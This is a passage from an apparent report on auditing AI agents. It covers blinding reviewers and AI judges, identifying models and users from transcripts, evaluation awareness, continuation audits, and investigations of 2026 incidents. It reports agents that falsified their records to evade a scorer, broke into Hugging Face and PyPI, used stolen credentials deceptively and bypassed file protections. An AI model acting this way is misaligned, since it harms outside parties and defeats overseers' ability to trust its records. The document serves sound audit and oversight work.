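The same risk arises in audits where people check an AI judge's flags. An auditor can avoid it by mixing flagged and cleared transcripts and removing the judge's scores and explanations. Reviewers then need more time because they have to search each transcript themselves.

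### Asking reviewers to ignore what they know

Telling reviewers to disregard names would be easier than removing them. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this approach in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people in 65 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers varied the person's race and gender across 520 prompts and also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither.

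They could therefore compare each answer with the one the same model gave when it really didn't know. The table shows the average distance between the two, measured in log-odds of answering "yes". A distance of 0 would mean the odds were identical, and a distance of 1.34 means they differ by a factor of about 3.8.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
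| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions also partly reduced the average differences between demographic groups, and adding the redacted version removed any measurable group difference. An auditor who checked only averages could therefore conclude that a judge had ignored the names, even though many of its verdicts had moved further from the blind ones.

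Christian and Mazor had success using a fresh copy of the model that had seen only the redacted scenario. When they gave that copy's answer to the original model, the original usually adopted it, and its decisions came closer to the blind ones than they had been with no instruction.

The models were less willing to do this when the user had a stake. In 60 disputes between the user and another person, both models favoured the user's side. When told not to, GPT-4.1 favoured the other person instead. When given a verdict from a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, Qwen followed it in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Both followed it more often when it favoured the user. For an audit, it is safer to use that copy's verdict directly than to pass it to a judge that knows the names.

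Both models are much weaker than current ones, which might follow such instructions better. Still, masking the text before the judge sees it takes little effort, and human reviewers can't consult a fresh copy of themselves.

### Blinding human experts

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, ran a randomised experiment at a neuroscience conference. Uchida assigned 245 reviewers either to see authors' names or not, and assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers from each group. Both groups received the same summary of each submission. Five years later, Uchida collected the submissions' citations and publication records.

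Reviewers who saw names scored students' submissions 0.53 points lower than other people's on a 10-point scale. Among blinded reviewers, the gap was 0.18 points. The gap between scores for submissions from highly ranked institutions and those from other institutions also shrank, from 0.79 to 0.54 points, though this change was marginally significant. Blinding had no significant effect on score differences by gender.

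Judged by citations, blind reviewers selected papers as good as those other reviewers selected. Their scores predicted later citations equally well, and Uchida could generally rule out that blind review reduced citations by more than five per accepted paper, when the average submission had about 26. But well-known authors may attract citations for the same reasons they attract high scores, in which case this comparison would understate how well blind reviewers select good papers.

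Blinding did not make the reviewers more consistent. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.26 when both saw the authors' names and 0.23 when neither did. Relying only on blind scores would have replaced 30% of the papers accepted on non-blind scores, but Uchida attributes about 25 of those 30 percentage points to chance differences between reviewers.

A field study by the psychologist Tim Pleskac and colleagues had more mixed results. According to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), anonymous review at a conference on decision-making reduced disparities for Asian first authors, but women and early-career applicants scored slightly worse. Reliability and validity hardly changed, and differences between individual reviewers had by far the largest effect. The two studies' results differ for junior researchers, so an auditor can't assume that blinding will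 always help the less established party.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at human reviews of more than 18,000 ICLR submissions. Papers from more reputable institutions got higher ratings, and the gap was larger when authors had posted their papers publicly before review, which let reviewers find out who wrote them. Between the least and most reputable institutions, the gap was at most about 0.19 points larger for posted papers. Reputation had the greatest effect on papers near the borderline for acceptance. Authors chose whether to post their papers, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Uchida's experiment.

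Uchida's design would suit an AI audit. Two reviewers could judge each transcript with the developer's name shown and two with it hidden, and faults planted in the transcripts would show which pair was more accurate.

### What a blinded reviewer can miss

Hiding information can also remove the evidence of a fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct agent runs and tested whether an AI judge could tell each faulty run from the original. The judge's score is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of matching clean runs it flags. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the judge can't tell them apart.

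When the judge assessed only outcomes, it flagged 45% of the faults that left the task's result intact. Its score was only 0.048, however, so it must have flagged about 40% of the matching clean runs too. Some of the faults didn't change the agent's final reply, so no judge could detect them from the reply alone. On these faults, the judge scored 1.00 when it saw every step and was instructed to check each one, but 0.69 when it saw every step and was instructed to assess only the reply. Reviewers therefore need both the relevant record and instructions to check it.

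Researchers still poorly understand how much context a judge needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found no earlier study that used several collections of text and varied only what the AI judge saw.

A coordinator who redacts material before review can easily remove evidence that reviewers need. File paths may reveal which company built an agent, but reviewers need them to judge whether the agent stayed within its permitted folders. The coordinator could replace each folder's name with a code and tell reviewers which codes the agent had permission to use. Test results may be the outcome that an audit hides from reviewers, but reviewers need to see them if the audit is checking whether a report of those results was false. Reviewers also need the task description. Letting a developer make the redactions adds a further risk, because the developer may have an interest in what is hidden.

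If one company's agents misreport failures ten times as often as another's, a reviewer who knows which company built an agent can also guess better on ambiguous transcripts. This might help decide which transcripts to read first. But in a comparison of the two companies, the reviewer would be relying on the reputations that the comparison is supposed to test.

An auditor can limit the loss from masking by collecting two verdicts. Reviewers first judge the masked record and lock their answers, then see the hidden context and judge again, explaining any change. If a reviewer clears an agent but condemns it after learning that it deleted a customer's files, the reviewer should identify something the agent did wrong before the deletion. If the reviewer cites only the deletion, the first verdict is probably the better judgment of the agent's conduct.

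## What reviewers and the audited model can still infer

A transcript with the names removed still contains the model's style, its tools and its task. A reviewer might work out the hidden name from these, and the audited model might recognise that it is being tested.

### Identifying the model from its text

Chat models word their replies in distinctive ways. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 replies from each of five models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. It was right 97.1% of the time on replies not used in training, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then trained and tested classifiers on altered versions of the replies.

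| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Replies without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Replies paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Replies translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Formatting only, with all text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The classifier was still right more than nine times in ten after text was paraphrased to disguise the model's style. Summaries hide more but can leave out evidence. Paraphrasing is also risky in an audit of honesty, because it can easily strengthen or weaken a statement such as "the main fixes are in place".

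Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models, depends on keeping the models anonymous. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a simple classifier based on word counts could identify a chosen model's replies with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested, where guessing would score 50%. In simulations, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change a leading model's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a similar classifier also worked on replies collected from three models through the site.

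Unlike most audit reviewers, a dishonest leaderboard voter can choose the prompt, collect every model's replies to it beforehand, and ask the model who it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) linked 64 unreleased models to ten providers by asking the models who they were, though another 14 stayed unidentified. Reviewers with a finished transcript can't ask, but a user in the transcript may have, so a coordinator should search for the model's answer.

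Classifiers also become less accurate as models change. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families. Their method identified the family 99.7% of the time on familiar versions and subjects, but 74.3% of the time when both were new. Sun and colleagues' method fell further, to 65.3%.

The strongest current models can identify the source of many texts without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 34 models from 11 companies to generate stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked five AI models who had written each one, without providing a list of candidates.

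| Model making the guess | Right company: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI texts | Right company: texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Scores for identifying the exact model were low partly because most of the models were recent. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Masking can therefore still work in a comparison of two new versions from the same company, but it probably fails for prose from two of the three largest companies if the reviewer is a strong AI model.

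These tests used prose or chat replies, while much of an agent's transcript is commands, code and tool results. People may also be much worse than classifiers at recognising models, just as the police supervisors in the Draft One experiment couldn't pick out the AI-assisted reports. But a reviewer could now paste a masked transcript into a chatbot and ask which model produced it, so an audit's rules should forbid this.

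### AI judges and text from their own family

Early research suggested that AI judges favour their own text because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its own news summaries from those written by two other models and by people. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at this, and found that the models favoured their own summaries more when they were better at recognising them.

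Other work found little such ability. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked to choose a text's author from a list of ten were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. They nearly always answered no when asked whether they had written a text. The models in Desai and colleagues' study were far better at identifying the company whose model wrote a text, but they also rarely named the exact model. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), whether models recognise their own text is contested.

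An AI judge can favour its own text even if it cannot identify the author. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with names hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from its own model with its average rank from the other seven, so differences in quality between answers cancelled out. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

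Showing the names reduced this preference by only 0.09 places. Hiding them therefore doesn't remove it, but the result doesn't prove favouritism. A model that identifies a particular drug as the right treatment will recommend it when answering and give higher scores to answers that recommend it when judging, even without recognising its own answers.

The preference extends to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,312 judgments from four families of older open-weight models. No model judged its own text. A family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, with each token given about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%,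 although this doesn't show that familiar wording caused the preference.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored selections that showed no trace of any model's writing style. Their preference for their own selections was no longer significant after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness, but labelling a selection as the judge's own or another's did affect its score. The paper concludes that familiarity was not a major cause of bias in this setting. This is compatible with Awuni and colleagues' result if judges respond to familiar wording, because these selections contained no such wording.

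The simplest precaution is to use judges from model families that are not under audit. This may not be enough, because some developers train their models on other companies' outputs. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the three best guessers attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The study did not test whether a Claude judge would also favour Kimi's transcripts, but an auditor should not rule it out.

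### Other clues in a transcript

In Desai and colleagues' tests, the models linked curly quotation marks and a missing comma before "and" to GPT, a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks to Gemini, and spaces around dashes to Claude. A coordinator can remove these clues with a short script that standardises punctuation, but Sun and colleagues' classifier lost only two percentage points when they removed all punctuation and formatting.

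Tool and file names can be more direct clues. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a reviewer who sees an agent open that file has a strong hint about the product. The coordinator could rename the file and tools consistently throughout the transcript, but that wouldn't hide which tools a model tends to choose, and Wang and colleagues' fingerprinting test relies on those choices.

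A date can rule out every model released after it, but it can also mislead. When Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a text must predate AI writing because of a date in it, its accuracy on AI prose based on a person's ideas fell from 80% to 35%. Still, dates rarely decided the verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the verdicts of three leading models changed no more than they did when the researchers repeated the question. In a transcript, the coordinator can shift all dates by the same amount, which preserves the order of events. This would need care if the task depends on a real date, such as the release of a software update.

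The task and any refusals can also help reviewers guess which company an agent comes from. Replies to maths, coding and harmful requests were among the easiest to identify in the Chatbot Arena study, perhaps because models differ in how they lay out a solution or decline a request. If one company's agents mostly handle customer service and another's mostly write code, reviewers can guess the company from the task alone. Giving both companies' agents the same tasks removes this clue. A coordinator can't safely remove refusals if the audit concerns how the agent responds to harmful requests.

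Redactions can themselves reveal what they are meant to hide. If one developer blacks out its internal tool names and the other has none to hide, the black bars identify the first developer. A blank that keeps the length of the original word can also reveal which of two names it covers. It is safer for one coordinator to apply the same rules to every transcript and replace each hidden item with a code of fixed length.

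### Identifying the people in a transcript

Removing users' names from real transcripts doesn't make the users anonymous. In December 2025, Anthropic released interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that an AI agent with web search could recover 6 identities from 24 interviews by matching scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues later identified 9 of 33 scientists and made two further matches that they judged to be wrong. Nobody could confirm the identities with certainty.

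Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers first removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agent identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. People who link to their profiles are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to stay hidden.

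Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. The best systems identified the person in 47% to 48% of them. When the six strongest systems with web search expressed high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker can discard most wrong guesses by keeping only the confident ones. Masking the names of people, places and organisations gave little protection. In a sample of interviews where the systems could already identify the person, at least one system still did so in 85.3% of cases after masking.

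Replacing details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy, but false details would be unacceptable in many audits. The researchers also searched all 1,250 real interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). This rate is much lower than for the artificial interviews because those all describe people with public web pages, and because the real interviews have no answer key to reveal missed matches.

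Some people can be identified from their writing alone. Without web search, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. It also named the accounts behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by the most active users. People who had published little were much harder to identify. In repeated runs, the model identified almost none of the Redditors whose names were completely unfamiliar to it.

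To protect users, auditors therefore have to restrict access to transcripts as well as redact them. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, scanned 17,930 messages between a careers chatbot and its users and found no direct identifiers. They still kept the full transcripts within the research team and published only paraphrased messages, because the text mentioned schools, employers and relatives' first names. An AI judge doesn't need web search to read such transcripts, and removing it eliminates one way of finding a user's name.

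An auditor who has published a great deal may also be recognisable from the style of the prompts, which would reveal that they are check queries. To reduce this risk, several people could write the prompts, or the auditor could reuse real customers' requests with their consent.

### Measuring whether blinding worked

An auditor can test the masking by asking reviewers to guess the hidden fact. The best time is after they have locked their verdicts but before anyone reveals the answer, and "don't know" should be an option. Medical researchers use Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each group:

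(right guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses

Suppose reviewers read 100 transcripts from company A's agent and guess whether A or B built it. If 60 guesses are right, 20 are wrong and 20 responses are "don't know", the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The index is 1 if every response is a correct guess, −1 if every response is a wrong guess, and 0 on average if reviewers guess at random. If the 100 responses are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.24 to 0.56. It should be wider if a few reviewers supplied all the guesses, because one perceptive reviewer could account for much of the result.

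Separate indices for each company help prevent a preference for one answer from being mistaken for recognition. If reviewers answer "A" every time, the index is 1 for A's transcripts and −1 for B's. Anyone who looked only at A's transcripts would conclude that the masking had failed completely, even though the reviewers couldn't tell the two companies apart. The formula also assumes two possible answers. With five companies, random guesses would be right only 20% of the time, giving an index of −0.6. Dividing the number of wrong guesses by four before subtracting it brings the chance value back to 0.

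The index can be positive even if no name or style leaked. Suppose A's agent reports failed tests honestly in 80 of 100 transcripts and B's in 40 of 100. Reviewers have heard that A's agent is more honest, so they guess A whenever a report is honest and B whenever it is false.

| Transcripts | Index for A | Index for B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Honest reports only | 1 | −1 |
| False reports only | −1 | 1 |

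Both overall indices are positive, but only because the reviewers noticed the difference in honesty that the audit was meant to measure. Among reports of the same kind, they can't tell the companies apart. If a company's name had been left in a file path, both indices would tend to be positive within each row too. The auditor should sort the reports by an independent record, such as the test log, rather than by the reviewers' verdicts, because a reviewer who recognised the company may have let that influence the verdict.

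Awuni and colleagues faced a similar problem when they measured judges' preference for their own model families. They could measure this bias only by comparing different judges' support for the same family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly measured which family wrote better answers, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall ability.

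Asking reviewers why they made each guess also helps separate leaks from inferences. A coordinator can run a similar check before the review starts by giving masked transcripts to a strong AI model and asking it to name the company and list its clues. If the model lists a file name, the coordinator can remove that name from the transcripts. An index of 0 is less reassuring when the judges are AI models than when they are people, because a model that can't name the author may still prefer familiar text.

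### Whether the audited model recognises the test

The audited model should not know it is being audited either. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". To assess it, they can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, train a probe on its internal activity, or ask an AI judge how realistic the test looks. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so searching the transcript gives only a lower bound on how often this happens.

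The realism win rate is one measure of how realistic a test looks. A judge compares a transcript from an audit with one from real use and decides which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit transcript, so about 50% would mean the judge can't tell them apart.

This score can depend heavily on how the auditor presents the transcripts. In spring 2026, Menon compared ten synthetic transcripts with ten real conversations, using two Claude models as judges. Showing the synthetic transcript second instead of first raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5.

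Using each order half the time removes that bias, but Menon found that the result also depends on whether judges score transcripts alone or in pairs. When the judges scored each transcript alone, every synthetic one had a lower average score than every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. In balanced pairs, the synthetic transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet and 4% to 7% with Opus. An auditor using Sonnet could therefore report either that the tests were nearly convincing or that they never were. The experiment was small, and both judges came from the same company.

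### Continuation audits

Small inconsistencies in the scenarios that Petri and similar auditors invent can reveal that the scenario is a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from real coding sessions instead. An AI model chooses a natural point to cut the session. The audited model then takes over as the agent, while an auditor model writes the user's messages and the tool results for up to three more exchanges. A judge reads the whole transcript but scores only what the agent did after the cut.

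The researchers used 100 public sessions to look for overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. In another, its own login failed and a colleague's login details were nearby. In the third, the user only asked questions and never requested a change. The 100 sessions, three scenarios and three audited models made 900 audits.

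| Scenario | Share of audits with the behaviour, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Bypassing the protection on a read-only file | 87–94% |
| Changing files when the user only asked questions | 6–31% |
| Using a colleague's login | 1–6% |

The read-only file is an ambiguous case because an agent might reasonably think the lock is a fault. When the researchers added a written rule against editing such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits.

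The audits looked about as realistic as their source sessions. In a subset of 90 audits, the win rate was 0.42, against 0.43 for the ten real sessions they continued. Audits that Petri built from scratch for the same scenarios scored 0.29. None of the models in the 900 audits stated outright that it was being tested, but five raised the possibility. A scan of the 100 real sessions flagged one.

These results favour the method, but the realism score gives it a considerable advantage. The judge sees the real opening as well as the invented continuation, so it may be responding mostly to the opening. Differences between source sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates. A stricter test would have the judge find the point where the real session ends. The openings also came from Claude, and none of the audited models was a Claude model, so a model might have noticed that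 it hadn't written the earlier messages. The scan for awareness did not cover this.

Continuation audits need only public transcripts, so they are still useful to outside auditors, who usually can't watch a model in private use as its developer can. However, public sessions may not resemble a particular company's work, and in some audits the agent never came across the opportunity to misbehave.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

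Evaluation awareness matters most if models behave better when they notice a test. Lim and Neo describe this as a known problem, but their experiment did not compare the behaviour of models that noticed with that of models that didn't.

There is some indirect evidence that evaluation awareness affects test results. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It also noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. The tests could have missed it because the model behaves well only when tested, or because they omitted the situations in which the misbehaviour occurs.

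Other findings don't fit a simple rule that models behave better in tests. Slater and colleagues' auditors found less reward hacking when they worked from a real codebase. If models hid this behaviour in artificial tests, they should have shown more of it in realistic ones. But the codebase also changed the scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of cheating, every model tried to cheat on evaluations. Perhaps a model is less likely to respect the limits of an exercise it recognises as a test, in which case awareness would make some behaviour look worse than it is in real use.

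To test directly whether signs of a test change an agent's behaviour, an auditor could run the same task twice and change only those signs. For example, the auditor could continue the same real session with a plausible file name in one version and a name containing "mock" in the other. If agents misbehaved in 10% of runs without the cue and 5% with it, the auditor would need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The cue would have to leave the task unchanged, since an agent may have good reason to treat a mock file less carefully than a real one.

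## Investigations of real incidents from transcripts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had attacked real companies or people. Investigators had to work out from the transcripts what the agents had done and why. Nobody had planted these faults, so the investigators had no known answer to check their findings against. They also had little time and incomplete records, and in one case the agents had falsified some of the records.

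### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified security flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

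At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company over three visits to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), addresses seven questions agreed with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their conduct. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded several others, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate.

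The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents wrote and did, but couldn't rerun that model's transcripts with a detail changed to find out what had caused an action.

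### Checking that the records were complete

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection is useful for reconstructing the attack, but it overrepresents the agents that took part. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in their data, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

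The extra material let the investigators correct some of their mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' joint projects. It was actually the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. This works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the dataset covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An estimate from 100 messages is imprecise. If the investigators had found 91 of them, for example, the 95% confidence interval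 would run from about 84% to 95%.

Tracing messages from the board can't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators and OpenAI both found agents exchanging files through outside services, although scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic. A count of messages doesn't measure their importance. Some transcripts broke off early, and the investigators didn't establish which forms of cheating the agents used in the work they submitted.

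The board may have been altered before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. They had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy, so they couldn't rule out that agents had changed the board.

### Records that the agents falsified

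The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, but the belief gave the agents a reason to tamper with the evidence. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in doing so. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifier that found these transcripts missed falsified entries by the agent that had founded the message board. Every falsification that the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They looked for agents that had used falsified entries to disguise serious misconduct and found none.

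METR acknowledges that skilful tampering might leave no evidence. The investigators still doubt that it happened, because they found no attempts that fell between crude tests and perfect concealment, and agents would probably have gone through that stage first. The argument is sensible, but it relies partly on the classifier that had already missed cases.

The 7% figure understates the consequences for auditing. An auditor can catch the program-repairing agent in a lie because the test log contradicts its report. If the agent can alter the log to match its report, every reviewer who compares the two will reach the same wrong verdict, including a second reviewer, a blinded reviewer and a script that counts failed tests. Altered transcripts also wouldn't be randomly distributed, since an agent with something to hide has the most reason to alter its record.

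The remedy is a second record that the agent can't reach, such as a log kept on a separate machine. Brundage and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs only at the highest of their four assurance levels. These agents falsified records during an ordinary benchmark run, so an auditor may need protected logs for much less ambitious audits.

The agents discussed tampering quite openly in their written reasoning and didn't seem to try to falsify it, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. An auditor with only the agents' actions and outputs would have found the false entries harder to recognise and could only have guessed at the motive.

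### Mistakes by the AI analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and pick out excerpts for people to check. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

The analysts made some basic mistakes. One analyst left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice each error, and they expect that others remain.

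The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst's account didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

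The second review would not have caught a bias that both analysts shared. About 5% of the agents under investigation had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to protect the other agents, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would have reduced this risk, but it would presumably have required OpenAI to show a competitor the reasoning of an unreleased model.

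The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand, but they couldn't have done the work in the time they had without AI analysts. They did not measure how often the analysts were wrong, and the miss rates of AI judges in published studies vary too widely to provide an estimate.

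### What OpenAI controlled

A critic could object that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation. It chose the dates, assembled the transcripts and supplied the model that read them. The period it chose ended on July 13, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used.

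The investigators also admit that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

In reply, they stand by their conclusions and point out that they took no payment and that OpenAI twice invited them back to examine broader data. They state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text notes it. Such a statement is useful because readers who can't see a redacted passage can still learn whether the investigators thought it mattered.

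This is a reasonable defence of the seven answers, but it doesn't help with the questions that the agreement left out. Readers learn a great deal about how the agents cooperated but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators also did not verify OpenAI's separate report on the incident.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own hacking tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and, on July 30, reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

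The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August came across a further set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

The first search, which relied on an AI agent, had overlooked the whole set. Even a perfect AI judge would have missed the January incident without the transcript. Tests of AI judges can't measure this kind of error, because they count only the faults in transcripts the judge has read. The prospect of an outside review helped before METR had reviewed anything, because it forced Anthropic to assemble its records again.

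Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known incidents, but this is a small test of its sensitivity, consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. The people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like, so the result is better evidence against further incidents of the same kind than against unfamiliar ones. It also does not rule out milder misconduct, and a Claude model may be lenient when it reads about other Claude models.

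### Why Anthropic withdrew its first reading

In July, Anthropic said that when Claude reached real systems, it had "treated them as part of the exercise", according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. The company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. Its evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this reading and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

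In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database using credentials that one of them had leaked.

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, editing what the model had just seen, and letting the model continue from there. Another Claude model simulated the tools' replies, so nothing reached the real internet. An AI judge then classified what Mythos 5 wrote and did. The table shows the results of each edit.

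| What Anthropic inserted | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details, as the model was about to commit to its plan | Acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted against it as often as before (about 45%) |
| A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never used the original route to publish the software; looked for a simulated route in 22% of runs |
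| A reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before its next action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

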